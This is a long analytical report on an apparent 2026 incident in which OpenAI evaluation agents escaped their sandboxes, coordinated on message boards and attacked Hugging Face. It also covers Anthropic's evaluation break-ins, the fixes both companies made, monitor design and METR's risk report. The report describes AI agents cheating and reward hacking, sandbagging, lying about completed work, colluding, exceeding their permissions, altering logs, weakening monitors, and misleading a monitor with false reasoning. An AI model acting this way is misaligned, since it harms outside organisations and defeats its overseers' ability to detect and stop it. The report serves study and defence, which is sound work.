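Each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks requires an agent to take control of a piece of software by exploiting a specified weakness, and the instructions rule out other approaches. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in July, each meant to work alone. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them made contact through the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

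The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, however, over 90% quickly joined in. These agents were not a random sample, since many had found the board while looking for a way to cheat. But METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. A few refused, including one quoted by OpenAI that called the activity "clearly unethical".

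About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal-only research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, but with its filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. The research model did most of the damage, but the public model's involvement makes it less likely that the behaviour was peculiar to one prototype.

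OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had already obtained the required answer by cheating and expected the scorer to check how they got it. They sought data on Hugging Face to help them get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so attacking Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

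### OpenAI's account of the causes

OpenAI puts much of the blame on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. During training, for example, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward, which in effect trained it to break rules. OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run behind the research model and found that agents had probed the systems around them increasingly often as the run went on.

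The second cause was the models' persistence, which OpenAI had encouraged because it helps with hard problems. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). Many of the tasks probably have no legitimate solution. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

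OpenAI describes these as tasks "without a safe exit". A person can report that an assignment is impossible, but these agents rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to end up on the message board.

The agents also trusted one another too readily. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to unapproved channels. One agent hesitated before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover real companies. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation.

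OpenAI trained the research model in May and June, while agents were using the first message board and could reach the internet through the package service. If OpenAI had closed both after the team's observation in late May, the model would have had fewer chances to learn that such shortcuts work. Acting on the warning would therefore have helped more in May than in July, when OpenAI could still have contained the model but had already trained it.

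OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". This explanation is hard to accept because more than a fifth of the test consisted of tasks that no model had solved, OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and agents had built a message board in May before building another in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* noted that Anthropic and Meta had since said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which seems inconsistent with treating it as a freak accident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the company still treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

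### Why the safeguards failed

The sandboxes were meant to keep agents off the internet and apart from one another. In its first public statement, OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated". But agents in different sandboxes used the same package service, which had its own internet connection, so agents that learned to misuse this one service could get past both barriers.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got through using flaws that even the vendor had not known about. That would be a reasonable excuse in most settings, but OpenAI was running these sandboxes to test how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. A sandbox that is secure only if the software around it has no undiscovered flaws is poorly suited to that test. The repairs of 5 and 6 July had a similar weakness. Staff closed the routes they had found and put the same agents back on the same tasks,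 with a rebuilt version of the same service.

OpenAI had also run the model without the safeguards that protect its public products. It had to switch off the classifiers to measure the model's hacking ability, but customers' agents also have instructions to stay within bounds, and in some products a second model reviews risky actions before they take effect. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its model tried to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the public ChatGPT product's instructions and tools.

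A hundredfold reduction is a large effect for safeguards that already existed, but OpenAI designed the measurement after the incident and calls similar results for its coding product preliminary. As a rough illustration, such a reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and on 10 July one agent was enough to find the credentials and share them with the rest.

The second model, which reviews risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked. OpenAI could have set this reviewer to alert staff without blocking anything, or to block only actions aimed outside the test. Either setting would have addressed the risk of blocking legitimate hacking and spoiling the measurement. The need to measure a model's full ability justified removing one kind of safeguard, but OpenAI also ran the test without the others.

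The same applies to chain-of-thought monitoring, which need not interfere with a test. OpenAI was already using it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations, because the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

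This estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then tuned its monitors on the same behaviour it was testing them on, but METR's findings make it plausible. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and although many wanted to alter the record of their actions, they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained altered entries, all of them small trials as far as METR could tell. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would therefore have had ample evidence of cheating, even though the record of their actions was slightly unreliable.

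More than a day would have been enough time for staff to act, since on 19 July they took five and a half hours to stop the tests after an alert. But on 27 June they had two weeks' notice and let the run continue.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped the tests

OpenAI has given only a partial account of how its staff handled the warnings. A team had seen the message board in late May, and the on-call staff had seen it on 27 June. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response to the 5 July outage did not know about the board or understand what communication between agents meant. They therefore treated the outage as an ordinary security problem that staff could fix by closing a hole. If they had known that agents in separate sandboxes had been helping one another for almost two months, they would have had reason to ask whether it was safe to restart these agents at all.

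OpenAI accepted slightly more blame in its blog post of 26 August than in the technical report published the same day. In the blog post it admitted a fault, writing that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while in the report it wrote only that they "could have".

Neither the technical report nor METR's investigation explains why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run on 27 June. Mowshowitz complains that the technical report contains none of OpenAI employees' reasoning, and the terms of METR's investigation excluded the company's response. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) count several missed chances to spot the activity and find the investigation's limits more alarming than its results. Their concern is justified because 27 June was the clearest moment at which existing safeguards had worked and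 a person then had to make a decision.

There is a fair case for the on-call staff, but it is weakened by the fact that they had already worked out that the agents were exchanging messages and moving through the network, neither of which the test allowed. Scanning alone would have been ambiguous, because it is normal behaviour for an agent in a hacking test, and before July nobody had seen agents attack another company as a group. Security staff also deal with many false alarms, and stopping a large evaluation causes delays and costs money.

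In late September the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the Straits Times reprint, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a further passage in which the employees say that no extra security measures followed.

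The warning is well documented because the Times saw the emails, but the employees spoke anonymously and the full exchange is not public. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that staff named OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, as the people who made most day-to-day security decisions. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for reporting them.

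### Failures of rules, coverage and authority

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have broken a company rule. Running a hacking test without the classifiers was standard practice, and no published rule required monitors on this particular evaluation. The agents broke the rules of their task, but OpenAI used sandboxes because it could not rely on the agents to follow those rules. The company's rules failed because they left gaps. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve its restart, so in June those rules were probably missing or vague. Without such rules, an on-call engineer has to weigh a strange observation against the disruption of halting other people's work, often at short notice.

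The failures of coverage were the easiest to avoid. OpenAI already had the monitors, the instructions and the reviewing model, and was using them on systems it considered more exposed. It had stronger safeguards on its customers' agents than on a more persistent research model it had set to work on hacking. Extending the monitors would have used computing power and caused some delay, but required no new technology.

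The failures of authority did more harm than the gaps in monitoring. OpenAI already had several warnings, and better monitoring would have added another. People saw the message board in late May, a security tool raised the alarm on 27 June, and the crash on 4 July showed that the package service was fully compromised. Any of these warnings could have kept the agents offline if it had reached someone who understood it and was able and willing to stop the work.

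These failures were of two kinds that need different remedies. The team that saw the message board in May had information that the leaders handling the July outage lacked, and a company can fix that with better procedures for passing on warnings. The executives who received the two employees' emails had a warning and the power to act on it, but if the Times report is accurate, they prioritized the release schedule. No escalation procedure can correct that choice, because the warning had already reached the executives, and nobody outside OpenAI knew about it or could overrule them.

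## What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after the incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to begin searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July. That day Anthropic found signs that Claude models had reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three break-ins at real organisations, the earliest from April. Both companies spent the following weeks rebuilding the systems that contain, watch and stop their agents.

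### Anthropic's own break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had switched off its usual filters for dangerous cyber activity, as it normally does in such tests.

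Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security removed it. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

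Nobody noticed the intrusions at the time. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, the two it reached had not detected them. Anthropic had the records all along, but it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact.

The July search also missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts it had not searched, while gathering material for an outside review by METR. The break-in happened in January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of a search that size, and a Claude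 model was judging other Claude models.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation and seemed to believe it. In a September follow-up, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop had given Anthropic "cautious optimism" in July, but that decision may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

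### Containing the agents

OpenAI's sandboxes failed in July because they all relied on one package service. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes built as virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the wider group of computers. High-risk work may not reach the internet directly or through another system, and must get any web material from a service that supplies stored copies. Other research can fetch live pages through that service only with case-by-case approval.

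OpenAI says it designed these controls assuming that any single component may be compromised, including through a flaw nobody knows about yet. This is the most important change in the design, because the old sandbox failed because of such flaws. An agent should now have to get through several barriers, though the benefit depends on how independent they are. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing shared services that could offer a way around the barriers.

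OpenAI also tightened access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. It quarantined the weights of the research model behind the July break-in. Limiting access to weights reduces the chance that someone starts a copy the security team doesn't know about, a problem OpenAI had in late July. It does not make a running agent safer.

Both companies use their own models to look for security flaws. OpenAI is building tools that regularly attack its research systems, and is adding decoys that trigger an alert if an agent accesses them. Anthropic wants evaluators to let the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model escapes, it should stop and report it.

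That advice comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a set of changes published on 31 August. Anthropic follows them itself and asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the same. By default, cybersecurity evaluations now run with no internet access, and someone must verify this before each evaluation. If a test does need the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. Instructions must also state limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment. The facts might be wrong, as they were in all four incidents, and telling a model it is offline gives it a reason to treat real computers as simulated.

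Checking the connection would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic had worked hard on security for months without taking this basic precaution. In April it had started a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and retired shared internal services. Anthropic concedes that "what this work missed was evaluations". OpenAI overlooked evaluations too, and both companies seem to have assumed that nothing done in a test could have real effects.

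### Training agents to stop

Agents at both companies kept trying when they could not finish a task by permitted means. OpenAI is therefore changing what it rewards in training. More of its graders, which score a model's attempts, now assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They give credit to an agent that correctly identifies a broken task, asks for clarification or stops safely. OpenAI is also training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original permissions even if they find exposed passwords.

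Setting the reward for stopping is difficult because a reward high enough to deter cheating can also make agents give up too easily. Suppose, for illustration, that a solved task earns 1 point, a cheat that the grader catches earns 0, and an honest stop earns 0.2. If the grader misses 30% of cheats, an agent that can always find a way to cheat averages 0.3 points by cheating, more than it gets for stopping. Raising the reward for stopping to 0.4 makes stopping score higher than cheating. But the agent then also does better by giving up on any task it has less than a 40% chance of solving honestly, and OpenAI wants agents that persist with hard problems.

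A penalty for cheating would help. If the agent loses 1 point when caught, cheating earns an average of −0.4 (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1), so even a small reward for stopping is worth more. But the agent may learn to avoid being caught instead of learning not to cheat. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it added a new monitor to its training environments, and modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Anthropic also tries never to reward or penalise a model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its real reasoning. In the spring it discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised written reasoning in a fraction of its runs.

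Anthropic has focused more on the tasks themselves. Evaluators must confirm that a challenge is solvable in principle before they run it. In April, well before the incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could obtain by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs.

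To find out whether such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce a model that would do serious harm, but weaker evidence about what happened in the real incidents. Anthropic later looked for the origin of Mythos 5's tendency to explain away signs that the internet was real. It found no single cause, and the tendency had not increased during training.

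Newer models behave better. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Even so, a 30% rate is too high to rely on training alone.

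### Detecting misbehaviour

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include the hacking tests. It now requires monitoring for much more of its research.

| Work in which the model uses tools | Before the July break-in | OpenAI's rule by 18 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Many of the most advanced runs | All runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
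| Evaluations | Not the hacking tests behind the break-in | All evaluations of models at that level |
| Any other use of Astra | No such rule | All of it, under a rule added after 7 August, when OpenAI decided the model might be at the Critical level |

The rule would have covered both models involved in July. But it applies only to models at or above a set level of capability, so OpenAI still has to judge correctly how capable a new model is. OpenAI's longer-term goal is to monitor every model connected to tools, which would remove the need for that judgment.

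OpenAI describes a system in which simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI says this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

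Anthropic tested its monitors on the transcripts of its models' break-ins. The new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, caught the behaviour reliably. The filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July. Monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact did worse. They missed the Mythos 5 case, which Anthropic considers the most worrying, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless.

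Mythos 5 wrote a false account of its situation, and the monitor accepted it. People usually worry that a model will write innocent reasoning to conceal a plan, but Mythos 5 did not need to conceal anything. A monitor is harder to mislead if it has information from another source about which systems are off limits. Anthropic's guidance now requires evaluators to give the monitor the scope of the exercise and let it see network activity.

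### The arithmetic of alerts

Even a monitor with a low error rate can bury its operators in false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company carries out 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are bad. The monitor catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (All the figures here are invented, though one bad run in 10,000 is more than Anthropic found in its July search.)

The monitor raises 95 true alerts (0.95 × 100) and misses five bad runs. It also raises 9,999 false alerts (0.01 × 999,900). Staff therefore receive 10,094 alerts, of which about one in 106 is real.

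If each alert takes half an hour to check, checking them all would take 5,047 hours. Over 30 days, that is about 14 alerts an hour, day and night, which would keep seven people busy at all times. A week has 168 hours and an employee works about 40 of them, so covering one position around the clock takes 4.2 people, and covering seven takes about 30. This doesn't allow for holidays, illness or a night when 50 alerts arrive at once. The reviewers would also need to understand what they were looking at, which, judging by the experience of 27 June, is not easy.

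A reviewer fatigued by a hundred false alarms in a row will tend to dismiss the next alert too. If reviewers wrongly reject one true alert in ten, the company acts on about 85 of the 100 bad runs instead of 95. Anthropic has already had a similar problem. Its automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

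A second automated check can cut the workload. Suppose it passes on 95% of the true alerts and only 5% of the false ones.

| Invented figures | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true | Bad runs missed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5 | 5,047 |
| Monitor and second check | about 90 | about 500 | 15% | about 10 | about 295 |

The workload falls by 94%, to about ten hours a day, but about five more bad runs go undetected. The smaller workload is presumably why OpenAI built its system in stages. The calculation assumes that the second check is independent of the first. If both checks read the same misleading reasoning, the second may reject alerts that correctly flagged bad runs.

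Agents that work together are easier to catch than these figures imply. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and a monitor would have needed to catch only one of them, provided that staff then looked for the rest. Each of Anthropic's harmful runs involved a single agent, so missing that agent would have meant missing the whole run.

### Stopping a run

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts, such as those for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

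On 27 June, the on-call staff decided they had no reason to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to let it continue, and they could not have called the alert false because they had already confirmed that the agents were sending messages and moving around the network. On 19 July, when the first alert came at 12:03, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before agents were reading OpenAI's stored secrets. In both cases, however, the rule would have applied only if someone had classified the alert as one of the most serious, and a network scan during a hacking test might not have qualified.

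An hour from detection to pause is short compared with Anthropic's harmful runs, which each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. But an agent can copy a password or delete a database in seconds. Anthropic's live monitor acts sooner. When it detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. False alarms are tolerable because staff can repeat a test ended by mistake. Stopping a large training run by mistake costs far more, which may be why OpenAI has kept people involved in the decision for now.

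OpenAI intends to automate more of its shutdown procedures and describes "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal. In August it was working on a system that would end an evaluation if the people paged did not answer quickly, and on a tool to halt every run of a given kind at once. Both would have helped on 19 July, because staff did not fully block new tests until the next day.

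It is less clear who can approve a restart. OpenAI promised to define who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a return to normal, but in August it was still deciding. Its Safety Advisory Group can make recommendations, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The choice of who approves restarts matters because OpenAI's worst decision in July was arguably to resume the tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over the package service. If the executive who approves a restart is also responsible for the release date, the 30-minute rule may lead to many pauses, all of them short.

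### How the work resumed

OpenAI and Anthropic were more patient in August. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It used the time to attack its own research systems, fix the problems it found, and extend its monitoring. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI said it would not start the largest planned run until it had evidence from them that its models were aligned.

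Anthropic paused outside parties' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own evaluations. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending manual review or a better monitor.

Both companies lost time to these pauses, and tying a restart to specific repairs is a better method than waiting a fixed number of days. But the companies chose the repairs and decided when they were good enough. Such a pause shows that a company will slow down when its executives are alarmed, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if only its staff were alarmed.

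### Incidents disclosed in the autumn

The first test of the new arrangements came on 4 September, when outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

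Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If so, they probably knew on 26 August, when OpenAI published its long account of agents leaving one another messages where they were not supposed to. The repairs to sandboxes and monitors do not address this failure to disclose, because the information had reached the people in charge, as the two employees' emails had before July, and they kept it inside the company. Harm to the wiki was slight, which may be why nobody felt obliged to report it, but the case would have shown outside researchers that the July message boards were not unique.

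On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out which behaviour the company will disclose, how it decides, and what each report will contain. The framework came with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, which could help if it gets observations like the one in late May to the right people.

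The six reports make OpenAI more open than it was in the summer, but they are a poor test of its fixes because the six months they cover began in March, long before most of the fixes existed. The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI can decide that an episode falls outside it, and no outsider could object if a report never appeared.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working on internal coding tasks had weakened one of its monitoring systems, though it did not rate the incidents among its most severe. The disclosure counts in favour of the new openness, but it also shows a limit of every figure for how much a monitor catches, since each is valid only if the monitor is still working when the agent misbehaves. OpenAI's principle that safeguards should be independent therefore has to apply to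 monitors as well, so that an agent has no access to the system monitoring it.

### What only the companies can check

Outsiders noticed the attack on Hugging Face and the posts on the wiki because both left traces on systems that OpenAI did not own. OpenAI's fixes leave no such traces when they work, and often don't even when they fail. Only OpenAI can tell whether every run that requires a monitor has one, how many alerts are false, how often the 30-minute rule has led to a pause, and who approved each restart.

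OpenAI's published figures do not show how much its monitoring adds to its total computing use. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total computing power it monitors. If monitoring uses 20% as much computing as the work it covers, it would add 10% to the total when it covers half of the computing used to run models, and 2% when it covers a tenth.

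OpenAI could publish the number of serious alerts each quarter and staff response times without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Readers would still have to trust its count, and a company can be honestly mistaken about its own systems. Until late July, for example, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines in their tests were connected to the internet.

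## METR's risk assessment across four AI companies

METR had reviewed both companies, and two others, before either disclosed a break-in by its agents. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. No law required the companies to take part, and they were not responding to a scandal, so the report is a good test of voluntary external review.

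### How the assessment worked

METR had planned the project since at least the autumn of 2025, when it told its supporters that it wanted to make the first comprehensive assessment of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry. Access depended on contracts, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating them.

Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.

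METR wrote the public report itself. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies "had no editorial control". METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small edits in response to their comments.

METR had less favorable terms for a later review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but a veto might have kept the public from ever learning that the review existed.

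METR assessed whole companies rather than single models. A company usually describes its tests in a system card, a document it publishes when it releases a model, but the same model is more dangerous in a company that gives it broad permissions and monitors it poorly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites METR's report to support the claim that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo sells or hopes to sell this kind of scrutiny, but the July break-in supports its case, since much of what went wrong was in OpenAI's monitoring and not just in the model.

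METR asked whether agents inside a company could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", which it defines as agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". For example, an agent asked to fix some code might use an employee's login to start extra machines and run more copies of itself on them. METR divided the question into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards).

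### Means

METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of how they used agents. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

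The models were much worse at planning an operation they had to hide. A METR researcher compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and asked Anthropic's best internal models to tell them apart. The models did little better than chance, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs.

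Feedback probably explains this contrast. An agent rewriting a program can run it, see what fails and try again many times, but an agent hiding from the company running it cannot practise, because one failed attempt may give it away. The hiding agent also has to keep its passwords working and make sure the cloud logs, billing records and command histories it leaves are consistent with each other.

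METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment at any of the four companies. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent could take about as much computing power as was allotted to the employee it worked for, run other agents on it, and hide this from casual oversight. It could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

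### Motive

METR found little sign that agents sought power for its own sake. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. But agents routinely cheated on hard tasks, and some hid it.

When one programming task was made hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Companies report much lower rates, which 80,000 Hours attributes to easier tasks. Newer models are not always more honest. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task 29% of the time, compared with 7% for the model before it.

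An agent that cheats to finish a task has an ordinary reason to start a rogue deployment, because its computing budget may run out before it is done. This motive requires no larger plan or grievance, which makes it more believable than a desire to seize power. It is also more common, since companies give agents difficult tasks and limited budgets every day.

METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks that try to measure a model's inclinations. It relied more on how agents had behaved during unrelated tasks, and collected the most informative cases in a catalogue.

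### The 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. METR adds cases as it finds them and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

| Source of the incidents | Number | How METR selected them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of models that the companies shared | 18 | The most interesting cases from a quick review of more than 100 cheating solutions |
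| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | Every case an AI agent found that Anthropic had described in enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same |
| Companies in the pilot, anonymously | 2 | The companies chose to share them |

METR rates each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (anything it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier.

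80,000 Hours describes two cases that illustrate the scales, though it does not say whether they are among the 44. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older OpenAI model for a task, but its account for that model had run out of credit. It noticed that the scorer would check only the final output, so it searched online for another model that was free and used that instead. This was fairly harmless overreach. In the other, a model got hold of the answer key for its own test and deliberately submitted a worse answer than it could have, reasoning that a perfect score might look suspicious.

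Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent did something that might have fooled its user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of the incidents "if applied".

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because METR could list only incidents that somebody had already caught. An agent that had successfully wiped its logs would not appear. METR acknowledges that it "cannot rule out the existence of much more severe incidents". The ranking also depends on a Claude model, and that same version of Claude committed seven of the incidents.

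The table is also weak evidence of which company has the worst agents. Almost half of the cases come from Anthropic's system cards, mostly because Anthropic described its models' misbehaviour in more detail than its competitors did. Google and Meta have no public cases in the catalogue, but this does not show that their agents never misbehaved.

### Opportunity

Agents usually work with the permissions of the employee who starts them, which often lets them launch jobs on the company's cloud computers. The systems that monitor agents did not cover some of these jobs. Protection of the model weights, the most valuable target, varied by company. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had none that was publicly known.

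METR got its best evidence on monitoring from one of its own researchers, David Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude. This is called red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise separately from the pilot. METR notes that it covered only "a subset" of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, but Rein found several new vulnerabilities and could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. He suspected that another 5 to 20 basic flaws remained.

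METR nevertheless concluded that current models would find this very hard. Rein could plan in private, whereas a model has to do its difficult thinking in writing, where a monitor can read it. METR estimates that the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read Rein's notes.

The argument depends on models being unable to carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR had good evidence for this. The companies gave it details of how their models were built, and from these it concluded that the limit applied to all the best ones. METR also tested models on four benchmarks with their written reasoning switched off.

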